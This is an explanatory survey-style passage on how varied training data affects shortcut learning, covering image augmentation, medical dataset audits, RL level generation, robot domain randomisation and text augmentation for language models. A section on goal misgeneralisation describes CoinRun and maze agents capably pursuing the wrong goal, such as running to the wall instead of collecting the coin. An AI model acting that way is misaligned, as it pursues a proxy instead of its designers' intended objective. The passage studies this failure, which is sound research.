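### Edits that suit some classes and not others

An edit can be safe for most classes and still change the correct answer for a few. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun measured this for random cropping in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different limits on how small a crop could be, and averaged 20 runs for each. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell steadily from 62% to 40%. Random cropping also lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

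The damage can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues reused the networks to classify 10,000 kinds of organism in another collection, training only a new final layer. For one class, picked from this very large number as a striking example, accuracy was 30% if the original training had included random crops and 70% if it had not. In a statistical test on ImageNet, random cropping brought no improvement for 4.5% of classes with a ResNet-50, 1.0% with a vision transformer and almost no classes with a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

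Balestriero and colleagues argue that such harm can occur when a crop changes the correct answer, because a model that still fits the old label is wrong about that crop. But this can't be the only reason that classes respond differently. Weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, doesn't edit pictures, yet it brought no improvement for 30.3% of classes with a ResNet-50.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that ImageNet's labels made the harm from strong cropping look worse than it was. Each picture has one official label, even if several would be correct. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and stronger cropping just makes a network choose one name more often than the other. The researchers therefore used a newer set of labels that accepts every plausible answer.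 For the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, accuracy fell by an average of 5 points with the official labels and 1 point with the new ones. With the new labels, strong cropping gave the best results for barn spiders.

Some of the harm was real. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions among the most affected classes into four kinds.

| Kind of confusion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
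| Similar objects | frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that often appear together | academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Two names for practically the same thing | sunglass and sunglasses | 16% |
| Unrelated objects | bath towel and pillow | 10% |

When augmentation lowers accuracy on one class, the cause is often the augmented images of another. A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to classify pictures of wheels as "car", which lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

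This may explain why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues had stopped using random crops on the classes that lost accuracy, but the misleading crops of cars stayed in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops on the classes that the network had begun to predict too often. The next table compares accuracy under these policies.

| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes |
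|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild crops for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes named too often | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The new policy gave the harmed classes almost half the improvement that mild cropping would have, with almost no loss of average accuracy. To find such problems, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' errors class by class, including how often each model wrongly predicts a class.

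Other transformations have similar effects. Researchers have found that RandAugment and colour changes tend to confuse classes that differ in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines differences between classes for methods that combine two pictures, such as mixup and CutMix. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method to reduce these differences. In tests on five datasets, the method reduced how much augmentation widened the gaps in accuracy between classes.

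### Shortcuts that nobody has noticed

Engineers can't design an edit for a shortcut they don't know about. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a skin-cancer dataset with pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used cameras of different quality, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth. A model could learn to associate cancer with rulers or a type of camera, neither of which would help with a photo from a patient's phone.

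A dataset audit can reveal some of these shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced an audit called G-AUDIT, which gives two scores to every attribute recorded with the data. One score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $A$ is the attribute, $Y$ the label and $H$ the uncertainty in bits. If half the pictures show cows, the uncertainty about the animal is 1 bit. Knowing a background that matches the animal 95% of the time reduces it to 0.29 bits, which gives a utility of 0.71. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance and for the number of categories.

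The other score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input alone. This matters because a diagnostic model usually receives only the image, not the clinic's records. A network might also predict the attribute indirectly, from signs of the disease. To prevent this where the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for malignant and benign cases.

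They applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing records.

| Recorded attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

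The attributes with the highest combined scores relate to how the picture was taken or stored and don't describe the patient. Drenkow and colleagues think these attributes are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic. They had resized all the pictures to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have inferred the original size from other traces. Someone who checked only for bias by age, sex or skin colour would have missed these attributes.

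The researchers estimated how much damage a shortcut with a utility of only about 0.05 could do. They added an easily visible mark to the pictures, linked it to the diagnosis with that utility, and trained a model. They then tested the model on pictures in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. AUROC, the chance of ranking a malignant picture above a benign one, fell by about 20 percentage points. This is close to a worst case, since real shortcuts are usually harder to detect and rarely reverse completely.

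G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In two of three tasks on medical notes that might contain stigmatising language, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In intensive-care records used to predict death, a missing temperature reading and the use of a ventilator were easy to detect.

A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Ventilator use, for example, could reflect how ill the patient is, and deciding whether a model should use it takes medical knowledge. The audit also covers only attributes that someone has recorded. The skin-lesion records included the picture's height but not whether it showed a ruler or ink marks. According to The Jerusalem Post, one model that had learned to link clinicians' skin markings with cancer produced 40% more false positives on pictures with them.

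An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified artefacts that were almost imperceptible to people, but the method still scores only attributes that someone has named.

Another approach, a variant of PEEL, starts from a trained model's mistakes. A program describes the pictures the model gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and compares the descriptions with those of pictures it classifies correctly and confidently. Language models turn the differences into suggested edits, which the program then tests on the model. On Waterbirds with a watermark, this variant identified both the background and the watermark as shortcuts, though in one run it found the watermark only after the background had been covered.

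The test has to measure changes in the model's score, not only in its final answer. When Alavi used eight shortcuts at once, varying one rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

No method can tell from the training data alone which feature is the shortcut. Alavi proves this for one core feature and one shortcut. In the stars and moons example, a star in a moon's usual corner counts as a star if the designers care about shape and as a moon if they care about position. Any model that gets 90% of such conflicting pictures right under one labelling rule gets 10% right under the other.

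## Varied environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model, called an agent, learns by acting rather than from labelled examples. It receives an observation, such as a screen image, and chooses an action. Sometimes it also receives a reward, a number that measures success, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Designers can vary the agent's whole environment instead of single pictures. For example, they can vary the layout and obstacles of a game level, a robot simulator, or the tools and prompts that an AI assistant works with.

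Changing a level usually changes the correct actions, so it isn't a label-preserving edit. If a pit moves, the agent has to jump at a different moment. Changing the speed in the train question similarly changes the answer but not the method. Nobody has to work out the new correct actions, though, because the game calculates the reward for whatever the agent does.

### How many levels an agent needs

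Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on new levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past monsters, saws and pits to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

The researchers trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on levels that almost never repeated. All the agents trained for 256 million time steps, so those with more levels practised each one less. The table shows how often the agents reached the coin.

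| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The number of levels needed depended on the network, as the number of backgrounds did in Hidayat's experiment with digits. It also depended on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes reached the goal in only 87.5% of new mazes, and they needed about 128,000 training mazes to reach 99%.

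Cobbe and colleagues also tried image augmentation on agents trained on 500 levels, covering random rectangles of each observation with random colours. This improved performance on new levels, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, and a penalty on large weights. Combining all three was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address similar causes of poor generalisation. Making the agents' actions more random helped more than any of the three, although the researchers trained those agents for twice as long. Coloured rectangles change how a level looks but not where its platforms are, so they can't replace new levels.

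*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on familiar and new levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point even improved scores on the training levels. The researchers think this is because a large set forms a natural curriculum. In eight of the games, agents trained on a single hand-picked hard level never learned to get any reward.

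In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the levels in a fixed order and sent them back to the first level after each failure. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels, but putting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### The coin at the end of the level

These experiments tested agents on levels from the same generator as their training levels, so the gaps measure overfitting. The generator always put the coin at the right-hand end, and training on more of its levels would not remove that regularity. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the coin is somewhere else.

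In one experiment, agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the end wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which also ended the level. In the test levels, the coin was at a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which an agent still acts capably in new conditions but gets little reward because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

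An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end both receive a reward of 10 on every training level they complete. Training adjusts an agent only according to the reward its actions earn, so it couldn't separate the two goals. The agent learned whichever goal was easier, as with the stars and moons. The reward was correct, so designers who checked it would have found no errors.

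The agents stayed competent because reaching the coin and reaching the wall require the same skills, such as jumping over pits. The layouts varied from level to level, so the agents couldn't rely on memorised sequences of moves and had to learn to handle unfamiliar obstacles. But the coin's position never varied, so heading for the wall still worked as a shortcut during training.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

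A simple calculation shows how small the difference in reward is. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and $b$ the share of those in which an agent that runs right happens to hit the coin. If it completes every other level, its average reward is

$$10 - 10\,\varepsilon(1-b),$$

compared with 10 for an agent that always collects the coin. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $b = 0.59$, running right earns 9.92.

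Two per cent was apparently enough, even though randomising 5% of the backgrounds did nothing for the cow model. The cow model lost accuracy by following the outline, which was less reliable than the background, whereas an agent loses no reward by following the coin, because the coin is always the source of the reward. Two per cent of 100,000 levels also gives the agent 2,000 exceptions to learn from. These levels probably make up more than 2% of its experience, because an agent that misses the coin may stay in the level for a long time without reward.

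The value of 0.59 comes from *CoinRun* (2023), a replication in which an agent trained in the usual way collected randomly placed coins in 59.1% of levels. A program that chose at random among moves to the right collected them in 55.5%. Much of the agent's apparent success was therefore luck, and its small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced their agents somewhat.

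*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level, including in positions they hadn't seen during training.

Agents needed more variation in a similar experiment with mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and widened the region step by step. Performance improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

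### Other mistaken goals

An agent can also learn to follow a feature other than position instead of the intended goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

In a third game, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped agents earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests. The agents had learned to pursue mainly the keys, which were only a means to the reward.

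The CoinRun agents learned two different shortcuts. They were trained using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to associate the end wall with reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

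Langosco and colleagues define "acting capably towards the wrong goal" precisely by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the path as an attempt to maximise some reward, and the other as the output of a fixed table that links observations to actions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation. They tested this definition on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the games they relied on watching the agents' behaviour.

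### Domain randomisation

Training robots on real hardware is slow and can cause damage, so engineers train them in simulators, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. A model can rely on details that exist only in the simulation. Domain randomisation varies those details during training so that relying on them no longer helps.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate objects on a table. This was supervised learning rather than learning by reward. For every training picture, the simulator

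- placed the target on the table with up to ten other objects,
- gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern,
- changed the number, position and type of lights,
- moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm and tilted it slightly,
- added random noise.

The label was the target object's exact position, taken from the simulator. The pictures looked nothing like a real room, but they didn't need to, because colour and lighting never indicated where the object was and the network had to use its shape and size. If the simulated scenes vary enough, a real table differs from them only in features that the network has learned to ignore.

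*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes domain randomisation as minimising the loss averaged over a scene's irrelevant properties. This is the same objective as in data augmentation, except that the simulator renders each scene from scratch instead of editing an existing image.

On 480 real webcam pictures, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy dropped considerably when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Removing other objects from the training scenes raised the average error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when other objects surrounded the target on the real table, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the target was alone.

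### A robot hand and automatically widened ranges

Someone has to decide how far to vary each property. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this decision at OpenAI. They trained an agent in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand, while another program worked out which turns to make. They varied the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity, delays in the motors, errors in the sensors and the look of the scene. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, works like this:

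1. Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real robot.
2. Each property has a lower and an upper limit, and the simulator draws its value at random from between them.
3. From time to time, the program sets one property to one of its limits, draws the others as usual and records how well the agent does.
4. If the average result at that limit is good enough, the program widens the range a little. If it is too poor, the program narrows it.

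By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, around the real value of 9.8.

The researchers compared agents on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, with a maximum of 50 successes in a row. The three snapshots below come from different points in one training run, and the last row comes from a longer and larger run.

| Ranges | Training time | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
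|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, first snapshot | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, second snapshot | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, third snapshot | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | – | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand-set agent and the third snapshot had the same training time and settings, and they did about equally well in simulation. On the real hand, the third snapshot, with its wider, automatic ranges, did almost five times as well. Each agent had only ten real trials, and results varied widely between trials, but the difference between the averages is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Hand-set ranges had worked better in the team's earlier project, where people had tuned them to the hardware of the time. The agent from that project averaged 18.8 successes then, but 4.0 when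 Akkaya and colleagues reran it on the updated robot.

Randomisation made an even bigger difference for the network that tracked the cube through cameras. Its average error in the cube's orientation rose from 4° in simulation to 129° in reality without randomisation, but only from 6.5° to 7.8° with it.

The best agent completed a full scramble of the Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving it, in two of ten trials, and at least half a scramble in six of the ten. It relied on a cube with sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, it never completed a full scramble.

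The camera network had learned to ignore variation in appearance, but the agent had to learn to detect variation in physics, because the right way to move a cube depends on its size and weight. Akkaya and colleagues found that the agent used its memory to adjust to the cube in its hand. In simulation, it eventually turned the cube over about 1.6 seconds faster than on its first attempt, and erasing the memory made it slower again for a while. After the agent had handled the cube for some time, a separate network could also tell from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

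The Rubik's cube agent trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. When the researchers fixed the ranges from the start, agents with wider ranges took longer to learn, and the researchers suspect that very wide ranges would make a hard task impossible to learn from scratch. Starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually was much faster. Later systems could learn simpler tasks with less computation. *DeXtreme* (2022) reports that an agent with hand-set ranges took about 24 hours to average 35 successes in a row at turning an object in a simulated hand.

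### Variety within each robot dataset

Many newer robot systems learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of seeking reward. Developers combine recordings from many sources into very large training sets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found that robots trained this way can still learn shortcuts, because each source contains little variety and the sources differ greatly from one another.

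Suppose one laboratory films only drawer tasks, always from the left, and another films only cup tasks, always from the right. The combined dataset has both camera angles and both tasks, but the angle predicts the task. A robot trained on it could reach for a drawer whenever it sees a scene from the left, whatever its instructions. Filming both tasks from both sides would help, but adding more recordings with the same pairing of task and angle would not.

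This result is consistent with the older experiments but doesn't test them directly, because an agent that copies demonstrations learns from a different signal than one trained with rewards.

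## Varied training text for knowledge and skills in language models

Language models also learn mainly by imitation. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of texts, such as questions with good answers, chosen for a particular purpose. Benchmarks with reworded questions show that a trained model can depend on familiar wording. More varied text at either stage might reduce that dependence.

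Most experiments on varied text are about whether models can recall stored facts rather than shortcuts. A model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it when asked about it in an unfamiliar way. A smaller group of studies uses training text that contains a shortcut, such as a word that appears in every correct answer.

### Ways to vary a text

When a model learns to predict the next token, the text supplies both the input and the label, so a paraphrase changes both, but it must keep the facts the same. For example, a paraphrase of "Ada Holm wrote the opera *Winter Harbour*. She comes from Bergen." must preserve the facts that Holm wrote the opera and that she comes from Bergen.

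| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Ada Holm is the composer of the opera *Winter Harbour*. Bergen is her home town." |
| New order of sentences | "Ada Holm comes from Bergen. She wrote the opera *Winter Harbour*." |
| Reversed statement | "The opera *Winter Harbour* is by Ada Holm." |
| New format | "Who wrote *Winter Harbour*? Ada Holm." |
| Synthetic document | A paragraph on the link between *Winter Harbour* and Bergen, its composer's home town |

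If the training examples are tasks, developers can also reword the instructions or ask for the answer in another format.

An AI model usually writes the variants. The prompt in *KItCAT* (2026) asks for a text of about the same length that keeps every fact but differs from the original in vocabulary, sentence structure and style. Nine other prompts each ask for a different style. A paraphrase that gets a fact wrong but stays in the training set is a false accept. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of legal models, reports a check for such errors. A program scores how closely each paraphrase matches the meaning of its original, and the developers discard those with low scores. This score could easily miss a small error, such as one wrong digit in a date.

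### Facts that a model can recite but not use

It is hard to tell whether a model trained on internet text worked out an answer from a biography or had seen the same question before. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

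They pretrained a small model from scratch on everyone's biography, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and then tested it on the same questions about the other half. The biographies contained every fact needed to answer them.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
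| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text. But it could answer only 33% of questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies, and few questions about anything else. A model more than five times as large still did poorly on the questions after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

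To find out where the models had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li fed them biographies and trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from a model's internal state at successive points in the text. In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta". In the model trained on five reordered wordings of each biography, the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the first one appeared. That model had attached the facts to the person's name, which is the only clue in a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"

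The other facts in a biography therefore work rather like a shortcut, because they predict the employer throughout training but are missing from the question. Their absence leaves the model without a way to find the right answer, whereas a beach behind a cow can point an image classifier to a wrong one. Reordering the sentences makes the other facts less useful for prediction, because any fact can then come first and only the name always precedes it.

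Adding questions to the pretraining data also worked. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on one biography per person mixed with questions about half the people, it answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. The researchers compare this to a student who studies to pass the test.

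Varied text about some people can help a model recall facts about others. In another experiment, the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. The model seems to have learned a general way of attaching facts to names. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the varied examples apparently have to resemble the unvaried ones.

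These results come from small models, with 124 million to 682 million parameters, trained on little besides artificial biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in later work with a billion parameters and biographies of 20 million people. Current commercial models are far larger, and their training text already includes most well-known facts in many wordings, so the experiment is most relevant to facts that appear in it only once or twice.

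### The reversal curse

Paraphrases of a text can still mention things in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" generally can't complete "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of facts the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after.

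| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the order was reversed, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, but these did not help because they covered changes in wording and not the change in order used in the test. The training data also included other facts in both orders, but the model did not learn the general pattern from them.

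The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4, a model now long out of date, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what text GPT-4 had been trained on.

The obvious remedy is to train on text in the missing order as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text twice, once normally and once with the words reversed but names and similar phrases kept intact. "Ada Holm wrote *Winter Harbour*" becomes "*Winter Harbour* wrote Ada Holm". They report that models trained this way answer reversed questions much better than models trained normally with the same amount of computation. The backward sentences are useful even though they are unrealistic,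 like the randomly coloured tables in robot simulators.

The training objective also matters. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text, correctly answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions, compared with 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. But training a model to fill gaps doesn't always enable it to retrieve the facts it has seen. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to restore hidden words in their set of biographies, it still couldn't answer questions about most of the facts, because it learned to predict each hidden word from the words closest to it, such as a city from its state.

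### Inferences that a model writes for itself

Models can reverse a statement easily when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the documents in its prompt. Many of the documents used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge.

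On questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiment, the model was nearly perfect when the documents were in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. It always chose names that had come after a description in training, whatever description the question gave. This suggests that a shortcut was part of the problem, as the model had learned which names tend to come last.

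Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to improve its training data. In one type of prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked it to list everything that follows from it. For example, it could infer "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In another, they gave it the whole training set and asked what follows from one document when combined with the others. They added these inferences to the original documents and fine-tuned the model on both. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the reversed questions about celebrities as the model had with the documents in its prompt, and it did better on many of the other tests.

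The inferences add no new information to the documents, but they state what the documents only implied. They also helped with plain rewordings of facts the documents stated directly, but helped little with categories about which the training set gave only one fact, such as the larger category each belonged to.

Augmentation also worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. If a document states the same fact twice, a model can predict the second statement from the first, so it learns little from the repetition. Similarly, earlier sentences in the biographies made later ones predictable.

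The evidence is weaker for skills than for facts. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught a model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, and augmented the examples with a short remark that identified the type of expression. With eight training examples, the remarks improved accuracy, but only if they came before the answer. Similar remarks written by a language model did not help. The benefit may therefore come from the model writing a useful first step when it answers, rather than from anything it learned from the variation.

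All these experiments used two versions of Gemini 1.5, which is several generations old. The invented words may also have made the prompts harder to use. If so, real names would increase the advantage of prompts over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Synthetic documents from a small source

A company may want a model to learn the contents of a few hundred documents. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, turn such a collection into a much larger one and continue pretraining on it. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

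1. A language model lists the people, places, concepts and other items in a document.
2. For pairs and groups of three items, it writes a new text about how they are related according to the document.

They applied it to 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens from them, about 350 for each original token. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the generated text and tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts. The table also shows results with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

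| Training | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph documents | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training repeatedly on the books themselves lowered accuracy below the original model's 39.5%. Training on paraphrases worked better, but adding more of them raised accuracy much more slowly than adding EntiGraph documents did, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. Paraphrases had been enough in the biography experiment, probably in part because each question there asked for a single stated fact, while questions about a whole article often require connecting several passages.

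Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which training teaches only the relations that a text states. Suppose the source states that the opera *Winter Harbour* is by Ada Holm, that Holm comes from Bergen, and that Bergen is in Norway. These four items make 12 ordered pairs. The source states the relation for three of these pairs, and a reader can deduce three more, which link the opera to Bergen, the opera to Norway, and Holm to Norway.

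In each round, a program picks one of the 12 pairs at random. If the source connects the first item to the second, the new document states how the first item relates to everything on the way. The opera's link to Bergen therefore appears in two cases out of 12, because it also lies on the way to Norway. The other two deductions appear in one case each. After $t$ rounds, the model knows on average

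$$3 + \Big(1-\big(\tfrac{10}{12}\big)^t\Big) + 2\Big(1-\big(\tfrac{11}{12}\big)^t\Big)$$

relations, which is 5.2 after 12 rounds, 5.7 after 24 and almost 6 after 48. It never exceeds 6, because no number of documents can supply what the source does not imply. The formula in the paper has many more terms of this kind, and it closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens.

The plateau that this model predicts also appears in practice. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared existing methods on the same collection of books, using up to 700 million synthetic tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every method levelled off, even when a stronger model wrote the text. For the methods that produce documents, using a stronger model raised accuracy by 4.5% on average, so some of EntiGraph's gain may come from GPT-4's writing skill and not just from variety. Synthetic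 questions and answers raised accuracy more per token than synthetic documents, but the test also consisted of questions, so part of that advantage may come from practising the test's format.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model devise its own ways of studying a text instead of using a fixed method. Their 8-billion-parameter models scored 66% on factual questions based on Wikipedia and 26% on FinanceBench, a test about financial documents. The reported improvements imply that ordinary fine-tuning scored about 16% and 10% respectively. Active Reading also did better than other forms of augmentation.

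### Shortcuts in fine-tuning data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI deliberately added shortcuts and other misleading regularities to either 10% or 90% of the examples in fine-tuning data. In the affected examples, correct answers to questions about a passage always contained a date, for instance, or always came from the later part of the passage. In arithmetic problems, the researchers added a final step such as "divide by 20" so that every answer lay between 1 and 5.

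The researchers compared three methods by training Llama models of three sizes and testing them on more varied questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate correct answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO uses single answers marked as good or bad. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and 90%.

| Regularity in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
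|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: particular words in correct answers | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic: answers between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Passages: a date in correct answers | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Passages: answers late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Passages: "no answer" is always correct | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

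No method was best throughout. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are fairly robust in arithmetic and that SFT is stronger on passages. But most of the differences between methods were already present at 10%, so they are weak evidence of resistance to shortcuts. The change from 10% to 90% is more informative, and SFT's scores fell the most. SFT's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's, so SFT may simply have changed the models more. In two further tasks with written constraints, such as ending every sentence with a given word, most models scored close to zero at both levels.

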